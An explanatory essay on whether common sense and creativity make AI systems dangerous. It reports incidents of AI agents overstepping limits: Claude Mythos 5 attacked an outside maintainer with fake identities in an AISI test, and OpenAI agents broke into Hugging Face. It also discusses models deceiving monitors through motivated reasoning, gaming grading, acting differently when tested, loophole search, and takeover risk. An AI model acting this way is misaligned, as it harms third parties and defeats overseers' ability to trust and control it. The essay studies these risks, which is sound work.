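Bostrom and Bensinger have the stronger argument here. Loosemore is right that a capable system would correct mistaken beliefs, because they make it fail at what it is trying to do. But a goal that people don't want it to have doesn't make the system fail by its own standards, so it has no similar reason to correct that goal. A successful swindler, for example, understands exactly what his victims want and expect, but he uses that understanding to cheat them.

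But this reply only shows that a system *could* understand people and ignore them. It gives little evidence about whether the systems companies build are likely to do so.

### What language models change

Bensinger assumed that developers would choose a system's goal before it understood human values. A language model gains much of that understanding first, by training on a vast amount of human writing, from which it learns what people usually mean and what they disapprove of. When developers then train the model to act as an assistant, they can ask for "what the user meant" without defining it, because the model already has some grasp of the idea.

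The literal-minded genie is a poor description of current AI. The Outcome Pump needed its goal stated as a measurement because it couldn't understand English. A chatbot told to get someone's mother out of a burning building would be very unlikely to suggest blowing up the building. Pinker and Mitchell were right that systems with broad abilities would generally also learn to interpret requests.

The other half of the dispute, whether a model will act on what it knows about right and wrong, is still open. A model learns from the same text that lying is wrong and how people lie. Later training has to make it act honestly, but developers can only reward what they can observe. If they reward a model for finishing tasks, it may learn to finish them even when that means breaking a rule it could describe accurately.

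### Too little common sense, and more of it

A system with too little common sense can do harm by accident. The office agent that couldn't find a colleague on the chat system gave another user that colleague's name, because it didn't recognise that a name has to belong to the right person. Safety researchers call this kind of unintended damage a side effect. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer and its instructions didn't mention vases. More common sense should prevent many such accidents, provided that the system also gives some weight to avoiding them.

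The same knowledge can make another kind of harm, deception, easier. To deceive someone, a system has to keep track of what that person believes and what would change their mind. Systems get credit for this same ability on tests such as the False Beliefs task, where they must identify what a character wrongly believes.

Knowing what ordinary life looks like also helps a system notice when something is staged. In simulated tests this autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly noted in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. More common sense therefore reduces accidents but can make deliberate misconduct more effective and harder to detect.

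### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave several AI models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people uninvolved in the exercise, and used fake identities to pressure them. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

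The circumstances made misconduct easier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. The instructions for that run had also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Even so, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Pinker correctly expected people to test such a system first, but these actions happened during testing.

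During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. This could have been an accident, in which the model mistook a real person for part of the game because it had too little common sense. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of the incident, published in October.

They used the fact that a model working on a long task regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. They took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they did two things:

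- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its actions.
- They separately asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack, which included preparing one, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

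So the model did not simply lack the knowledge. Many of the models that failed the car wash question succeeded once someone stated the missing fact, but stating the facts 16 times did not stop Mythos 5. An explicit ban worked much better, in 22 cases out of 25, but a person with common sense wouldn't have needed it.

### Why a test of judgement doesn't measure behaviour

If the questions had been a safety exam, Mythos 5 would have done well with the full set of clarifications, and the result would have been badly misleading. Many tests of common sense and morality similarly describe a situation and require the model to say what would be right. In the AGI scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, models earn credit for everyday moral judgement by giving such answers.

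One reason that what a model says when asked can differ from what it does during a task is that asking whether an attack would harm a real person draws attention to the one consideration that matters. During the task, the model has to think of it unprompted. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which models attacked contained any explicit reasoning about real harm.

The model can also answer a question correctly without giving anything up, whereas it fails the task if it refuses to attack. A learner driver who knows every speed limit may still speed when she is late for work. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training to behave as intended carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of that training to confirm this.

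Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, still showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

### Excuses that all point the same way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although 2026 was the actual year.

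In one argument, the model reasoned that no legitimate exercise would involve attacking a stranger, so the target couldn't be a stranger. The model had learned the rule against harming outsiders but used it to justify an attack on one.

Every invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Their evidence for the cause is indirect, and they can't verify that a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour.

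Mythos 5's behavior doesn't fit either side of the older dispute well. Loosemore expected that a system that overrode strong evidence would be too incompetent to be a threat. Mythos 5 overrode strong evidence and was still a capable hacker, although this attack failed. But it doesn't closely resemble Bensinger's genie either. A genie that didn't care about people wouldn't need to convince itself that its victim was imaginary, and a ban usually wouldn't have stopped it unless obeying served its goal. Mythos 5 looks more like a system that has learned human norms and learned to get around them when they obstruct its work.

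Such excuses can also mislead people who monitor the model. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as AISI's and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic had not seen a model try to manipulate real people this way in any earlier incident or internal test.

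Anthropic also replayed the run many times without real internet access, and found that timing mattered a lot. In replays that started from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but this fell to 13% when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum".

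The fall from 83% to 13% is the best evidence here that common sense can make a system safer. A thought about possible victims made a large difference when it came before the model had committed to a plan. But the researchers put that thought into the model's own reasoning. AISI came closer to giving the model a fact and leaving it to work out why the fact mattered, but did so later in the run and with much less effect.

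### Did the newer models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasons that models gave when they held back:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
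| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack when attacking is easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

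Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 started the attack in at most 13% of attempts. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score is hard to interpret because the model so often recognised that the results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

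Anthropic and AISI interpret the improvement differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, whereas AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they had noticed the test. In 2% of the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. Its successors did so much more often.

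Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic has since examined its models' internal workings for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. According to results quoted in cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), these signs appeared in 32% of test transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gives little indication, cheema complains, of how much or in which direction this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

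Without that information, researchers can't tell whether a model with a low rate of misconduct avoids harming people in general or only during tests. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test. Checking this would require scenarios that Claude can't tell from real work, and these become harder to build as models learn more about what real work looks like.

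## Does creativity make a system dangerous?

The paperclip maximiser is imaginary, but real programs have often met their goals in ways their makers didn't foresee, usually without harming anyone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from researchers who breed programs, robots and simulated creatures on computers.

Digital evolution imitates natural evolution. A researcher starts with a population of random designs and a fitness function, a formula that scores each design. The computer copies the designs that score best, makes small random changes to the copies, scores those, and repeats the process for many generations.

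### The creatures that were supposed to jump

Peter Krcah used this method to breed simulated creatures, built from blocks, that would jump as high as possible. It took him two attempts to discover how hard that was to specify:

1. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test.
2. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved, because a tower's centre of gravity is high up to begin with.
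3. To rule out towers, Krcah changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. A motionless tower now earned nothing.
4. Some of the new creatures were very tall and scored almost ten times better. They consisted of a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. A creature of this kind kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

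Krcah saw that his two scores had failed only when he watched the creatures move, because the figures themselves looked excellent. Both scores would work well for comparing frogs, since a frog that jumps higher raises both its centre of gravity and its feet, but a computer can build bodies that no frog has, and for those the scores didn't work.

### Inventions and loopholes

The same kind of search also finds solutions that researchers welcome. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. A computer searched for the fastest way to walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground, and the team assumed that walking this way was impossible. The search found that the robot could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

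The elbow walk and the toppling pole both came from making random changes and keeping whatever scored higher. The first is an invention and the second a cheat only because of what the researchers wanted, and Krcah's score left part of that out. Rejecting every strange-looking result would have eliminated the elbow walk too.

Loopholes are often easier to find than the intended solution. A long body can topple with one kick, but jumping requires limbs that work together. In another case, a program called GenProg had to repair faulty number-sorting software. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed it by making the software return an empty list.

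Lehman and colleagues count such results as creative under the standard definition. A sceptic could call this plain search, since the computer had no concept of jumping and would have kept any accident that scored well. That is fair, and the toppling pole was effective only at raising the score. But if blind search can find gaps that careful researchers missed, a system doesn't need anything like human imagination to find them. The danger would then depend on how many options the system can try and how people score its success, whether or not the results count as creative.

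Three arguments connect this inventiveness with danger. The first is that a system will find ways to reach its goals that a list of prohibitions doesn't cover. The second is that its discoveries can do harm even if it does exactly what it is told. The third is that a system inventive enough to do AI research could improve itself until people can no longer control it.

### Getting round a list of prohibitions

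When Krcah closed one loophole, the search found another close by. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the same would happen with advanced AI. He imagined an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it plans to invent a new one. When they stop it from giving people any drugs, it decides to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. Each time, it picks the plan closest to the old one that the rules still allow. Eventually the AI is too capable for anyone to edit, and it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

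The argument has three premises:

- The system searches for whatever best achieves its goal. If the programmers block one plan, it will tend to find another that works for the same reason.
- The world contains too many similar plans for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a programmer could ban the centre square and check that no other square does the same job. Nobody can check every chemical that might make people happy.
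- The programmers can't specify exactly what they value. If they could, they would make that the goal and wouldn't need a list of exceptions.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not do. This is safer, but it would also prevent most welcome surprises, such as walking on elbows, which nobody would have thought to list.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, objected in the comments that sensible developers wouldn't build such a system. He thought maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions would so obviously fail that people would look for other designs. Language models partly support his view, because their developers don't write the goal as a formula with exceptions. But developers do reward models for succeeding at tasks, and what they reward can differ from what they want, as it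 did with Krcah's scores.

The best current evidence for the argument comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

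The incident fits the argument in that restrictions failed and the agents were pursuing a high score. It doesn't show that they had a single fixed goal they would pursue by any available means. METR (2026) had found in a June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to seem to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

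Prohibitions also sometimes work. An explicit ban prevented Claude Mythos 5's attack in most replays, but the researchers already knew which attack to forbid, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about plans that nobody has thought of yet.

### Harmful discoveries made to order

A system that does exactly what its users ask could still be dangerous because of what it discovers. Some discoveries help attackers as well as defenders, and a more inventive system will make more of them. People get hurt if attackers learn of such a discovery before everyone has protected themselves.

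On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some of the encryption used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the encryption. They don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods.

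It is hard to tell how serious the encryption flaws are. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the flaws are grave but difficult to exploit. Outsiders can't check because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named an affected algorithm.

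The companies' secrecy also makes it hard to judge how creative the models were. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discovery, while the companies' statement credits researchers who were testing the models. An earlier case is better documented. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

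Defenders gain from the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives people time to act, and that people come to trust cryptography when it survives repeated attempts to break it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in July by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because organisations are replacing their old algorithms anyway, unless AI undermines *all* the hard problems that the new algorithms could rely on. He also mentioned "Minicrypt", an imaginary world in which some secure ciphers exist but two strangers can't set up a secret code over a public line.

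The reply is convincing if defenders hear about a weakness first and can act on it. Here they did hear first, as far as anyone knows, and replacements already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch to new encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. But thousands of other organisations have to switch too, and attackers can target any that haven't. New encryption also can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and stored. The companies also point out that laboratories outside America are doing research, so whoever finds the next weakness may not tell anyone.

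Businesses expect the same race in ordinary hacking. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The letter also said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some signatories, including Microsoft, sell security products and so benefit from these warnings, but the break-in at Hugging Face suggests the threat is real.

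### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War, gave the classic argument about self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
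3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument explains why the superintelligence bill in Congress covers AI that automates AI research.

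The fourth step also requires that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of redesigns would then fit into two years. Now suppose that each redesign takes a year, but the first adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never pass 20 points. A machine that designs a better machine therefore leads to an explosion in the first case but not in the second.

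METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is the best current evidence on which case is more realistic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the estimate.

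That "if" matters a great deal. A single doubling would make research twice as fast and leave it there, while an explosion requires the speed to keep rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no system can yet design and develop its successor without people, and that this isn't inevitable. It also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If eight times the code brings only about twice the progress, writing code was probably not the main thing holding research back. (The two comparisons use different periods, so this is only a rough inference.)

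Creativity may be the missing part. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended tasks. They had some of the strongest AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This fits the earlier finding that AI-generated research ideas looked better before anyone tried them.

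It is less clear how much open-ended work AI research needs. Researchers can quickly check whether a change makes a training program run faster, but not whether they have chosen the right problem. If enough progress can come from changes that are easy to check, AI could improve itself substantially without being good at choosing problems.

### How fast the effects arrive

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its abilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless they are reformed. The researchers also consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

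In the same week of November 2026, Christiano gave a much more urgent warning at a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person against the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers a takeover "something like a coin flip".

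He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both figures assume the same pace of development, he must expect the danger to grow quickly. After a first year at 10%, the risk would have to average about 25% in each of the next two years to reach 50% over the three years. Both estimates are one expert's judgement.

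Christiano's reasons draw on two of the arguments above. He expects AI to speed up AI progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He also worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Krcah's creatures gamed their grading in much the same way, though they couldn't do damage outside their simulation.

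In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Kapoor and colleagues agree with Christiano about much of the direction but disagree about how much protection slow institutions give.

Whether slow institutions limit the danger seems to depend on the kind of harm. A company with a new drug has to wait for a trial, but someone with a new way to break into computers doesn't need anyone's approval. Slow organisations can even make things worse by delaying the switch to safer cryptography. So the argument from slow institutions explains why AI's benefits may take decades much better than it rules out sudden damage. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this by calling for more resilience.

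The evidence doesn't establish Christiano's figure either. Getting past the restrictions on a test is far easier than holding power against governments trying to take it back, and METR's June report found no real cases of agents going to extremes to gain lasting power. Christiano would answer that the past few months have looked roughly as one would expect shortly before something very bad. If he is right, waiting for a clear case would take too long.

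### Would a creativity test have given a warning?

Creativity probably doesn't make a system dangerous. In the Divergent Association Task, a model lists unrelated nouns, so it has no goal to reach and no restriction to get round. The Alternative Uses Task is closer to dangerous behaviour, since using a brick as a paperweight and using a fall to win a jumping contest both give something a new purpose. AGC-Bench is closer still, with problems such as opening a jammed drawer using household objects. But in all of these tests the model is asked for unusual answers, so the results can show that it is able to find an unexpected route, but not that it will take one when it isn't supposed to.

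AGC-Bench scores rise with general ability, so a high score might still correlate with skill at hacking or cryptography. An ordinary test of coding or reasoning might predict those skills just as well. To show that measuring creativity improves the prediction, researchers would have to control for general ability, as Schapiro and colleagues did when they compared word tests with creative writing.

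Tests of variety may be relevant to safety. If 700 agents each have a 1% chance of getting past a barrier and they all try independent methods, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%, but if they all try the same method, it is still 1%. The repetitiveness that Jiang and colleagues found in chatbots' answers may therefore make large groups of agents a little safer, and training models to give more varied answers could make such groups better at finding loopholes. This is speculation, because those studies measured variety in mottos and metaphors, not in attempts to break into computers.

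More direct evidence was a better warning. A month before the break-in at Hugging Face, METR reported that agents routinely overreached on hard tasks. The attack on HAWK came more than four months before the December announcement, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries because they were testing what their models could do in cryptography.

Researchers could also test whether a system exploits loopholes. They would give it a goal and some restrictions, then count how often it reached the goal by a method they hadn't foreseen and wouldn't have allowed. They couldn't list those methods in advance, so someone would have to examine what the system did, as Krcah had to watch his creatures.

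Even then, a system might behave differently during the test. In one story that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

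Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. Some organisms evolved to use their speed-boosting tricks only part of the time, at random, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds across generations and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The organisms were simple programs with no awareness of being tested.
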